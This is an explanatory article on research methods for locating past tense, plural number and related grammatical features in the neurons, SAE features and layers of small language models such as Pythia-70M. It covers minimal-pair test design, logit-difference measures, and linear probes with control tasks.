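# Locating past tense, plural and other grammatical features in the neurons of small language models

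## Tense, number and the inside of a small language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives every word, or piece of a word, in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Even very small models handle much of English grammar. For example, Pythia-70M, which has about 70 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The men in the park". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain such behaviour by what happens inside the network. For grammar, they look for the layers and single units that represent a verb as past or a noun as plural, and for the ones that turn this information into a correctly inflected next word.

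### How English marks tense and number

A grammatical feature is a category, such as past tense or plural, that a word carries in its sentence. Tense relates an event to a point in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014) gives the example of "walk" and "walked", where the ending "-ed" places the walking before the present. English verb forms distinguish only past from non-past, so a present form can also describe the future, as in "The train departs at five o'clock tomorrow". Aspect concerns whether an event is complete or still going on. In "was talking", "was" carries the tense and "-ing" carries the aspect.

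In English, number is the contrast between singular and plural. Nouns show it, and a present-tense verb agrees with its subject ("the dog runs", "the dogs run"). The ending "-s" marks the plural on a noun and the singular on a verb. Past-tense verbs have the same form in the singular and plural ("the dog ran", "the dogs ran"), except for "was" and "were".

The visible form that expresses a grammatical feature is its surface marker, and English has several kinds.

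| How English shows it | Present and past | Singular and plural |
|---|---|---|
| Regular ending | walk, walked | dog, dogs |
| Irregular change | sing, sang | man, men |
| No change | put, put | deer, deer |
| Another word | is talking, was talking | the deer is, the deer are |

English has only about 200 irregular verbs, but they include the dozen used most. A unit that responds to words ending in "-ed" would miss the past tense of all twelve, and might well respond to "hundred". Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, therefore class "words ending in -ed" as a lexical rather than a morphological concept. Much of the difficulty in this research is telling the two kinds of concept apart, which is even harder for words like "put", where one form serves two functions (syncretism).

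### One prompt through Pythia-70M

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released a family of models for this kind of research. The smallest, Pythia-70M, has six layers. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) examine it step by step using the prompt "The man I saw yesterday", which calls for a singular verb such as "is".

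A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 50,304. Here each word is one token, and the model receives the numbers 510, 637, 309, 3047 and 11066. These numbers hide the spelling, so the model can't tell from 564 ("go") and 4566 ("goes") that the two words are forms of the same verb. The vocabulary also contains "s" on its own, but the model rarely produces it. Training therefore has to build the link between "go" and "goes" into the weights, much as a learner of English has to memorise "is" and "are". The tokenizer splits rarer words in linguistically unnatural places. For example, "uphold" is one token, while "upholds" is "up" followed by "holds".

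An embedding table then replaces each token number with a vector of 512 numbers. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Five tokens make five streams. Each layer contains an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which in Pythia work side by side:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

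Information moves from one token's stream to another's only through attention. Each layer of Pythia-70M has eight attention heads, and each head computes three shorter vectors from every stream: a query, a key and a value. The head multiplies the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the products into weights that sum to one, and uses these weights to add up the values. If the query from "yesterday" matches the key from "man", much of the value from "man" is added to the stream of "yesterday".

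Some such transfer must happen, because the model predicts the next word from the last stream and the noun is three tokens back. Solinsky and Pakhomov initially hypothesized a direct transfer from "man" to "yesterday", but the real route may be less direct. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, a twelve-layer model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. They found that number passes from noun to verb between the third and eighth layers, mostly through other tokens.

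The MLP handles each token's stream separately. It rescales the stream to a vector *x* and compares it with 2,048 stored patterns, one for each neuron. The activation of a neuron is

*n* = *g*(*w*_in · *x* + *b*)

where *w*_in is the neuron's pattern, *b* a constant, and *g* a nonlinear function that lets large positive values through and flattens strongly negative ones to about zero. The neuron then adds a fixed vector of its own, *w*_out, to the stream, multiplied by *n*. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, reserve the word "neuron" for the value *n*, after the nonlinearity, and they have a reason to look there. Without *g*, one could rotate the coordinates of the hidden layer, undo the rotation in the next matrix and get exactly the same output, so no single coordinate would have any special standing. Because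 *g* acts on each coordinate by itself, this trick fails, and single neurons are likelier to mean something. Usage varies, though. Sajjad and colleagues apply "neuron" to any one coordinate of any component, so counts from different papers are not always comparable.

After the sixth layer, an unembedding matrix turns the last stream into 50,304 scores called logits, one per token, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities. The logit of "is" minus the logit of "are", called the logit difference, equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Researchers use it to measure how strongly the model favours the correct form. Because every component only adds to the stream, the logit difference can be split, apart from a final rescaling, into shares for each head and each neuron. A neuron's direct share is *n* times the dot product of *w*_out with the unembedding vector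 of "is" minus that of "are". This share excludes the neuron's effects through later layers.

Pythia-70M has 12,288 MLP neurons. Only 18,915,328 of its parameters are in the layers; the rest, nearly three-quarters of the total, are in the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. GPT-2 small, also common in this research, has 124 million parameters, twelve layers, a stream of 768 numbers per token and 3,072 neurons per layer, or 36,864 in total. Its MLPs run after attention rather than in parallel with it, so they work on a stream that attention has just updated.

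### Polysemantic neurons and SAE features

Many neurons are hard to describe briefly. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite one in an image classifier that was highly active on both lipstick and wild boars. A single concept may also be spread over many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to undo the mixing. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe an encoder that maps an activation vector *x* to a much longer vector *a* = σ(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc), and a decoder that rebuilds *x* as *W*_dec *a* + *b*_dec. The nonlinear function σ helps to keep most entries of *a* at zero. Training reduces the difference between *x* and the rebuilt version while limiting the number of nonzero entries in *a*. Each column of *W*_dec is a direction in activation space, called an SAE feature. Solinsky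 and Pakhomov's larger SAEs for Pythia-70M turn 512 numbers into 32,768, of which only a few are active at once.

An SAE feature may not match a grammatical feature, even if its label names one. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, describes one SAE feature from layer 1 of a Pythia-70M model as "past tense forms of verbs" and another from layer 2 as "instances of the verb 'was' in various contexts". GPT-4o mini wrote both descriptions from examples of text that activated the features, and they are useful guesses about where to look. The first feature could still turn out to detect only a handful of common past forms. Researchers also dispute whether SAE features are better units than neurons, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give equally sparse descriptions.

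### What it means to locate a grammatical feature

When researchers report that they have located plural number in some layer or neuron, they may mean that the information is readable there, that the model uses it there, or that the model computes it there. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make similar distinctions and argue that researchers often slide from a weaker claim to a stronger one.

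Readability is the easiest to show. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell singular from plural from the activations alone, then test it on new examples. Lasri and colleagues point out that readability is necessary but not sufficient for the model to use the information. If no probe of any kind could recover number from a layer, later layers could not get it from there either. But a probe may detect information that nothing later in the model uses.

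A linear probe can recover a value that a network does not use, as Darade and Thorat (2026) showed with arithmetic in *Represented Is Not Computed*. They trained ten-layer transformers to report the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. (For 255 in base 16, the digit at position 1 is 15.) The textbook method divides N by B^D, rounds down and takes the remainder after division by B. Linear probes recovered the quotient from the activations at the token for D with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, which suggested that the networks used this method. Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions receive from that token with what they would have received on a different problem. No answer changed when the other problem differed only in N or only in B, but when it differed only in D, the networks switched to its answer 99.84% of the time. The answer positions were therefore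 using that token only for the value of D, even though probes could recover the quotient there. Probes also recovered much of the quotient from untrained networks with random weights. These results don't show how often the same thing happens with tense or number, but they do mean that a good probe score alone cannot show whether a network uses a feature.

To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to remove or change it and see whether the output changes as expected. Even if it does, the component they altered may only pass on what another part worked out. In "The man I saw yesterday", disabling the attention head that carries number to the last token would damage agreement, but the singular probably comes straight from the embedding of "man". In "one deer", by contrast, the noun by itself is neither singular nor plural, so some part of the network has to combine it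 with "one", and that part can reasonably be said to compute the number. Showing what a component computes, and not just that it affects the output, is what Hu and colleagues call the step from causal relevance to causal role. They ask researchers to state the operation they think a component performs and to test predictions that would fail if it did something else. The size of the damage is a poor guide on its own, because later components sometimes compensate for a missing one.

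### Input-side and output-side units

The prompt "While the teacher was talking, the student" should continue with a past form such as "asked". An input-side unit is active at "was" and registers the tense of a word already read. An output-side unit is active at "student" and makes "asked" more likely relative to "asks", even though "student" has no tense. A search for neurons that respond to past-tense words would find the unit at "was" but could easily miss the one at "student". The blog post *past tense features* traces this prompt through Pythia-70M. In the early layers, the SAE features with the largest effect are at "was", and attention in layer 3 (counting from 0) moves the tense information to the final word.

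Larger models show a similar division by depth. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 SAE features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the first half of the layers, the features mostly matched the tokens that activated them and had almost no direct effect on the output. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both the match and the effect were weak. The word that activates a feature can also differ from the word the feature promotes. When they strongly amplified a feature that is active on "primary", the model mostly repeated "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text.

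Neurons follow the same trend. In five GPT-2 medium models, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found that "prediction neurons", which raise the scores of a particular set of tokens, become more common from about halfway through the network. Just before the end of the network, neurons that lower such scores outnumber them. These relative depths would need to be checked in Pythia-70M, which has only six layers for the whole sequence.

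### Why researchers use small models

Pythia-70M has only 12,288 neurons, so researchers can switch off each one in turn and record what happens to the verb. This ensures that they don't miss an important neuron by leaving it untested. But the neurons also form about 75 million pairs, and the SAEs in *past tense features* contain some 590,000 features, so even in a model this small, researchers filter these candidates before testing them, and the search is incomplete. Another advantage of the Pythia models is that their training text is public, along with 154 saved stages of each model's training.

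Small models are also less capable. After "The dogs that the cat sees", Pythia-70M gives the wrong form "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" 0.00005, a logit difference of about 0.3 in favor of the wrong form. Solinsky and Pakhomov report that such errors are common among improbable verbs and do not occur among probable ones, so results depend a good deal on which verbs are tested. The weakness is more serious on other tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats Pythia-70M as a boundary case. Its accuracy on that study's task was between 30% and 67%, while the Pythia models from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters all reached at least 92.9%. A model that often fails at a task may have no settled mechanism for researchers to find.

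It is also unclear how far findings from small models apply to large ones. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that circuits (subsets of units that researchers claim produce a behaviour) for several simple tasks stay fairly consistent across Pythia sizes, even where the particular components change. This is encouraging, but it covers only one family of models. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, found that the type of attention a model uses matters more than its size, and that in the Qwen2.5 family the circuit for recalling facts collapses abruptly to a single bottleneck above a certain scale. Solinsky and Pakhomov repeated their experiments on number in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, which is safer than extrapolating, and got similar results.

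## Writing test sentences that separate word form from grammatical meaning

A neuron that is active on "walked" and "jumped" but not on "walk" and "jump" may respond to either the past tense or the ending "-ed". Researchers distinguish between such explanations mainly through their choice of test sentences. For every rival to the grammatical explanation, they need at least one sentence where the two predict different activations.

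### Minimal pairs

The basic tool is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the grammatical feature under study. Solinsky and Pakhomov pair "The man that the dog bites" with "The men that the dog bites" and compare the activations. Only the subject's number changes, so a unit whose activation differs between the two sentences is responding to number or to something that changes with it.

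Benchmarks of grammatical ability use the same term for a correct sentence and an incorrect one, such as "The teacher is good" and "The teacher are good". Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why such comparisons work better than the probability of a single sentence. They treat a sentence *s* as the product of a message *m* and a yes-or-no variable *g*, which records whether the writer expressed the message grammatically:

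P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) · P(*g* | *m*) · P(*m*), summed over all *m* and *g*

A grammatical sentence is still improbable when its message is unlikely. GPT-2 gives the incorrect "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because texts seldom mention several moons. "The moons emerge" and "The moons emerges" have nearly the same message, so most of the difference between their probabilities comes from grammar.

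### Spelling, participles and irregular verbs

To rule out that a unit is only detecting "-ed", researchers need past forms without that ending, such as "sang" and "ran", and words with it that are not past forms, such as "hundred" and "naked". Pythia-70M never sees letters, but its tokenizer can split a rare verb so that "ed" becomes a separate token, and a unit can respond to that token. Verbs like "ran" are useful because they change the stem and attach nothing to it, as Osmelak, Xu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Systematicity between Forms and Meanings across Languages Supports Efficient Communication*.

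Participles are harder to exclude. In "She has walked", "has" carries the present tense and "walked" is a past participle. In "the baked bread", the participle works as an adjective and the phrase has no tense. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) combines three tenses with four aspects to get twelve English verb forms, and in that grid "has walked" is present tense with perfect aspect. A list of past-tense examples that includes "has walked" therefore mixes two grammatical features.

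Regular verbs can't separate the past tense from the participle, because both end in "-ed". Some irregular verbs can, because they have a different form for each, such as "sang" and "sung" or "gave" and "given". Others, such as "brought", have one form for both. In "The woman brought the mail", "brought" looks like a past-tense verb, but in "The woman brought the mail was delighted" it is a participle, and the woman is the person to whom someone brought the mail. *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects* (2018) uses "given" as the unambiguous control for "brought", and *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) uses "shown" similarly in its tests of Pythia-70M. A simpler precaution is to make the subject a pronoun, because "brought" is almost certainly past tense after "She".

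### Syncretism and the words to the left

A verb's forms make up a table, with one slot for the past tense, another for the past participle and so on. *Unsupervised Disambiguation of Syncretism in Inflected Lexicons* (Cotterell, Kirov and colleagues, 2018) defines a form as syncretic if it fills two or more slots of the same table. "Sing" has five forms (sing, sings, sang, sung, singing). "Talk" has four, since "talked" is both past tense and past participle, and "put" has three. The noun "sheep" is syncretic because it fills both the singular and the plural slot.

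Syncretic forms make good test words because they have no surface marker for a unit to respond to. If a unit is active on "put" in the past and inactive on "put" in the present, it must be using the context. In decoder-only models such as Pythia and GPT-2, that context must come before the test word, because the activations at a word depend only on that word and the words to its left. In "She put", the verb must be past, because the present would be "puts" (except in constructions such as "I suggest she put"). "They put" could be either. The sentence may go on "the chairs away last night" or "the chairs away every night", but those words cannot affect the activations at "put". If a researcher labels that "put" as past because of "last night", the label relies on information that is unavailable to the model at that word. BERT reads the words on both sides, so the same sentence would be a fair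 test for it.

The same goes for nouns. "The sheep" can be singular or plural, while "one sheep" is singular and "these sheep" is plural. *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word, and requires the text before that word to show which version is correct. Each sentence's score is the log-probability of the rest of the sentence given that text.

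An apparent agreement error can also turn out to be grammatical. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* that "The officer experience" looks wrong, but "experience" could be a noun, as in "The officer experience is overwhelming". Putting a phrase between the subject and the verb avoids this ambiguity.

"Talks" is ambiguous in a different way from "talked" because it can be a form of either a verb or a noun. The ending "-s" often causes this problem. In "The city houses ten thousand people", "houses" is a singular verb, and in "The city houses are smaller than the country houses" it is a plural noun. Solinsky and Pakhomov ran a parser over 100,000 sentences and kept a word as a verb only if the parser tagged it as one more than 75% of the time. They applied the same threshold to nouns. This filter removes the worst cases, though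 a word kept as a verb may still be a noun in one use out of five. As with "-ed", the remedy is to check that units that respond to plural nouns are active on "men" and "children" and inactive on "runs" and "bus".

### Auxiliaries and time adverbs

The cue to tense may be in another word. In *past tense features*, each past prompt, such as "While the teacher was talking, the student", has a present version that differs only in the auxiliary, so a model can succeed by detecting only "was". Varying the first verb would remove this shortcut, for example by pairing "While the teacher spoke" with "While the teacher speaks", and then "sang" with "sings".

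A time expression can set the tense of a sentence before any verb appears. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as "In 1960 there", which calls for "was" or "were". In OLMo2-7B, they found a single direction in the residual stream at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22, that affects the tense of the next verb. When they replaced the value along this direction with the value from a prompt with another year, the predicted tense changed to match. In the early layers, the swap also worked more than 90% of the time with values taken from four-digit numbers that were not years. Part of what looks like information about tense may therefore be information about numbers that look like dates.

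If every past-tense sentence in a test set contains "yesterday", the test can't show whether a neuron responds to the verb or the adverb. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a set of Russian minimal pairs, changes only one of the two at a time. In a sentence with "zavtra" (tomorrow) and "poletit" (will fly), it replaces either the verb with "poletel" (flew) or the adverb with "vchera" (yesterday). An equivalent English test set would include past verbs without a time expression and past-time expressions without a past verb.

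### Frequency, meaning and tokens

Adding irregular verbs helps distinguish units that respond to the past tense from those that respond only to "-ed", but it can also introduce a difference in word frequency, since the most common English verbs are irregular. If the past list contains "said", "went" and "had" while the present list contains "jumps" and "bakes", a unit that responds to common words will seem to respond to the past tense. Frequency also affects a model's output. According to *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018), a model might assign higher probability to singular verbs whatever the subject, because they are more frequent.

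The size of the effect depends on the test and probably on the model. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) uses BLiMP, a popular collection of English sentence pairs, to compare accuracy when the correct sentence has the more common words with accuracy when it has much rarer ones. The gap was as high as 13.7% in a group of models that included OPT-125M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small.

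*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilt all 67 of BLiMP's sentence types with common, rare and very rare words. Rare words made sentences much less probable, but accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower on the very rare versions than on the common ones. On morphology, which includes agreement, the median change was a gain of 0.4 points. This is encouraging for studies of agreement, but all the models tested were far larger than Pythia-70M, which may be less robust to rare words.

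White and Arase control the frequency of each inflected form rather than the dictionary word, so they count "walks" and "walked" separately. This matters for tense because "said" is much more common than "says". *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) replaces a verb only with verbs from the same narrow frequency band. Studies of neurons could match their lists of past and present verbs in the same way.

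Word meaning can mislead much as frequency can. Solinsky and Pakhomov found an SAE feature in Pythia-70M's embeddings that seemed to respond to plural nouns for people, such as "children", and not to plurals in general. If they had tested only nouns like "men" and "teachers", they could have mistaken it for a general plural feature. Test nouns should therefore include animals, tools and abstract nouns as well. For tense, each verb should appear in both forms, so that its meaning stays the same across the comparison. Sentence structure should vary too, because another SAE feature in Pythia-70M contributes to plural verbs only when other words separate the subject from the verb.

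Uneven tokenisation affects both the activations and the output. When a word like "upholds" is split into two tokens, a researcher has to decide whether to measure the neuron's activation at "up", at "holds" or at both. The word's probability is the product of its two tokens' probabilities, so it tends to be lower than that of a one-token word. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) confirms that differences in token length bias comparisons of sentence probability.

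Most studies therefore keep only words with a single token in both forms. This reduced Newman and colleagues' list of 3,562 verbs to 1,265 for GPT-2. Solinsky and Pakhomov also required lowercase words with a space in front (Pythia has a token for "say" but splits "SAY" into "SA" and "Y"), which left them with 367 verb pairs and 1,700 noun pairs. They also gave all sentences in a set the same number of tokens. The words that pass these filters are mostly common ones, so the results may not hold for rare verbs.

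### Eight words and three detectors

The following table shows invented activations for three imaginary units at the last word of each prompt. The first unit detects the ending "-ed", the second detects a verb in the past tense, and the third is active on any word that follows a past-time adverb or a similar expression.

| Prompt | "-ed" detector | Past-tense detector | Past-time adverb detector | Which unit the row singles out |
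|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday she walked | on | on | on | none |
| She walked | on | on | off | adverb detector |
| She sang | off | on | off | past-tense detector |
| She put | off | on | off | past-tense detector |
| She has walked | on | off | off | "-ed" detector |
| One hundred | on | off | off | "-ed" detector |
| Yesterday's bread | off | off | on | adverb detector |
| She walks | off | off | off | none |

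A study that compared only "Yesterday she walked" with "She walks" would get a perfect result from all three units, whether they detect the adverb, the "-ed" ending or past tense. Adding "She walked" identifies the adverb detector, which doesn't respond to a sentence without "yesterday". Adding "She sang" distinguishes the other two, because "sang" is past tense but has no "-ed" ending.

Rows that look interchangeable can rule out different explanations. A unit might respond to any event that is over, whatever the grammatical tense. It would be active in "She has walked" but not in "One hundred", while a detector for the spelling "-ed" would be active in both, so a researcher needs both rows to tell them apart. "She put" is a stricter test than "She sang" because "put" has no surface marker of the past, but a unit might also respond to the word "put" wherever it occurs. "She can put" would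 reveal this, since a past-tense detector should be off there. Real neurons have graded activations, so each row would need many words, and the researcher would compare averages or whole distributions.

### Measuring the model's choice

To find out what the model does with tense or number, researchers also need a measure of its output, usually the logit difference between two word forms. If a model gives "is" a probability of 0.30 and "are" 0.015, the logit difference is ln 20, or about 3.0. It would be the same with probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.000015. This is useful because a component that raises both probabilities by the same factor doesn't change the measure. But the measure also doesn't show whether the model was likely to write either form.

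Minimal pairs help to remove a constant preference for one form. Let *D* be the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". If the model has a fixed bias *b* towards "is" and an effect of number *e*, then

*D* after "The dog" = *b* + *e*

*D* after "The dogs" = *b* − *e*

and *e* is half the difference between the two values. With *D* at 3 and −1, the bias is 1 and the effect of number is 2. The calculation assumes that the bias is the same after both subjects, which is more plausible the more alike the sentences are.

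A single verb pair is convenient but risky. "Is" and "are" often introduce a progressive ("is running"), and "has" and "have" often introduce a perfect ("has run"). Solinsky and Pakhomov warn that a search based on one such pair may find units that respond to these constructions and mistake them for number units. Newman and colleagues show how much the choice of verbs can affect a score. If the only possible continuations of "The keys to the cabinet" were "are" (0.6), "is" (0.1), "exist" (0.1) and "exists" (0.2), a test with only "are" and "is" would give a perfect score of 1. Counting both verbs equally would give 0.5, because the model prefers the wrong form of "exist". The total probability of a correct form would be 0.7.

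Newman and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, on real sentences with a prepositional phrase after the subject. It scored 0.96 with a few hand-picked verbs, 0.76 with 1,265 verbs weighted equally, and 0.84 with the verbs weighted by the model's probabilities. Equal weighting suits a claim that some unit inflects verbs in general, while weighting by probability suits a claim about the text the model is likely to write. The prompts in *past tense features* use 123 verbs with equal weights, while Solinsky and Pakhomov's score, built from their 367 pairs, gives more weight to more probable verbs.

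Even with many verbs, the measure may leave out some of the model's correct continuations. After "The senators that the skater", BERT's ten most likely words include "saw" and "met", which are correct but do not mark number. Hanna and Mueller had this problem with "The woman shown the mail". They took "was" as the sign that Pythia-70M had parsed "shown" as a participle, and a full stop as the sign that it had not. Both were improbable. The most likely next word was "to", which fits either reading, so they left these sentences out of their later analyses.

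One remedy is to choose a prompt with few likely next words. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested 13 models on "In 1960 there" and the same phrase with other years. In each model, "was", "were", "is", "are" and "will" together received more than 90% of the probability on average. The smallest model was Pythia-1B, so the figure would need checking in Pythia-70M.

### Closing tokens and the course of training

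*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses closing tokens to exclude unwanted continuations. After "I love", the singular "book" is not yet a mistake, because the text could continue with "book clubs". The paper therefore compares "books." with "book.", where the full stop makes the singular clearly wrong, and multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each version. The disadvantage for research on neurons is that the model predicts the full stop one token later than the noun, so the score depends on activations at two positions. A neuron's direct contribution at the last word of the prompt accounts for only part of that score.

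They applied 32 such tests to 27 training checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The preference for the correct form barely changed at first, began to grow before 100 million training tokens, and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion, early in a training run of 300 billion. By the end, the models assigned the correct form roughly 30 to 35 times the probability of the incorrect one, a log-probability difference of about 3.5. The embeddings of the test words settled much later, after more than 100 billion tokens.

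These figures are averages over all the tests, and individual results varied more. Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M gave "He see you." a higher probability than "He sees you." The researchers suggest that "Does he see you?", which contains the words "he see you", may be more frequent in the training text. Anyone looking for agreement neurons in Pythia-70M should first check that the model gets the chosen sentences right.

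Nine of the 32 tests concern singular and plural nouns. In six of them, earlier words such as "these", "every" or "a new pair of" determine whether the noun should be singular or plural. The other three, "I love books", "I eat bananas" and "He wears boots", depend on the rule that a singular countable noun normally needs an article.

The study lists "tense inflections" among the things it tests, but none of its 12 verb tests requires a choice between the simple past and the present. "He has called", "We had talked" and "The book is written" all test participles. In the last of these, the wrong answer is the past form "wrote". The three phases therefore do not show when Pythia learns to put a verb in the past tense.

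## Finding the layers where tense and number can be read

Once the test sentences are ready, researchers usually look for the layers where tense or number can be read. They train a separate linear probe for each layer and leave the language model unchanged.

### Probing one layer at a time

To probe Pythia-70M for tense, a researcher runs the sentences through the model and saves the residual stream at each inflected verb, such as "walked" in "She walked". This gives 512 numbers per verb at every layer. If the tokenizer has split the verb, researchers usually take the last piece. *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) compared the first piece with the last and found that the last worked better in 98% of its 247 tasks.

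The researcher then splits the data by verb, so that all forms of a verb, such as "walk", "walks" and "walked", go into either the training set or the test set together. For each layer, training a probe means finding a vector *w* and a constant *b* such that *w* · *x* + *b* is positive when the activation vector *x* comes from a past-tense verb and negative when it comes from a present-tense one. The researcher then plots the probe's accuracy on the test verbs at each layer.

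### Why a probe may learn a list of words

The embedding of "walked" is the same vector wherever the word occurs, so a probe can memorize that "walked" is past, that "sang" is past, and so on through the vocabulary. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the same shortcut for parts of speech, where a probe links the embedding of "walk" directly to the tag "verb". Even a linear probe has enough parameters to memorize labels this way. Unless the vectors have a special arrangement, a linear probe on 512 numbers can reproduce any division of 513 words into two groups, and usually of many more. It could almost certainly learn random labels for all 734 forms in Solinsky and Pakhomov's list of verb pairs.

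Splitting the data by word, so that no verb appears in both the training and test sets, shows whether a probe has only memorised a list of words. Suppose the training set includes "walked" and "sang", and the test set includes "jumped" and "ran". A probe that has only memorised the training words will do no better than chance on the test verbs, which is 50% if half of them are past tense, while a probe that has found something common to past-tense verbs will do well on both sets.

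### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, took another approach, which is to measure how much a probe can memorise. They give each word form a random label, keep that label wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe again. For tense, the labels might look like this:

| Word form | Real label | Control label |
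|---|---|---|
| walked | past | present |
| walks | present | present |
| sang | past | past |
| sings | present | past |

The only way to learn the control labels is to recognise the words. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe gets 960 of 1,000 test verbs right with the real labels and 700 right with the control labels, its selectivity is 96% − 70%, or 26 percentage points. If a second probe scores 97% and 93%, its selectivity is 4 points, and the second probe's slightly higher accuracy is less impressive because it can learn almost any labels.

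Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast when they probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 neurons raised this to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy, but the linear probe was still more selective. The larger probe also tended to label singular names ending in "-s" as plural, such as "Operations" in "Cara Operations Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that it was combining a plural marker with separate evidence that the word was a name. If so, the probe had learned to separate singular from plural names itself, rather than reading that distinction from ELMo.

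*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for giving a word like "love" only one label, when it can be a noun or a verb in real text. The same is true of "put", so control tasks are a poor comparison for the forms where context matters most.

Control tasks also add little when the data is already split by word. A probe can't predict the random label of a word that wasn't in its training data, so with a strict split its control accuracy falls to chance, and selectivity is just its accuracy on the real task minus chance.

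### What a split by word leaves open

A probe tested on a verb it hasn't seen, such as "jumped", has still seen the ending "-ed" on other verbs. Acs and colleagues kept the target words in their training and test sets separate, and their probes of multilingual BERT identified verb tense with an average accuracy of 91.7% across languages. A small network without pretraining, which read the same sentences letter by letter, reached 90.7%. The gap was wider for number on nouns, where the scores were 93.5% and 88.9%. Much of a probe's accuracy on new verbs may therefore come from spelling.

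Other verbs in the sentence can also reveal the tense. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, trained probes to find the tense of a sentence's main verb from one vector for the whole sentence. None of the main-verb forms in the test set occurred as targets in training, but a simple classifier based on word statistics still got 77.7% right, where guessing would get 50%. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb had the sentence's most common tense, so the classifier could use the other verbs as clues. In Pythia, a probe at one verb might pick up the tense of a previous verb in the same way. Sentences that mix tenses, such as "He said that she walks", would help show whether it does.

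### Inflection and word identity in 25 models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, including Pythia-6.9B but not Pythia-70M. They used annotated text in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. At every layer, they trained a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer of 64 neurons to identify a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and, as a separate task, its inflection. The English data contains 54,816 words in 11,720 different forms, with eight inflection labels: singular and plural for nouns; base form, past and third person for verbs; and positive, comparative and superlative for adjectives.

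Their linear probe has a solution that they can calculate in one step:

*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*Y*

Each row of *X* is the activation vector of one word, and the matching row of *Y* marks that word's correct label. The constant λ, set to 0.01, keeps the weights in *W* from growing too large. Multiplying a new activation vector by *W* gives a score for each label. The following table shows accuracy (in percent) and selectivity (in percentage points) for English in two of the models.

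| Model and measure | Start | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, inflection accuracy | 93.9 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 95.6 | 90.9 |
| GPT-2 small, inflection selectivity | 34.7 | 57.6 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2 small, word identity accuracy | 84.0 | 73.7 | 67.1 | 61.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-2 small, word identity selectivity | 10.0 | 17.1 | 15.2 | 13.4 | 12.1 |
| Pythia-6.9B, inflection accuracy | 94.2 | 98.2 | 97.4 | 96.6 | 95.3 |
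| Pythia-6.9B, inflection selectivity | 1.7 | 34.7 | 41.6 | 45.7 | 48.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B, word identity accuracy | 98.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B, word identity selectivity | −0.2 | 11.7 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 14.1 |

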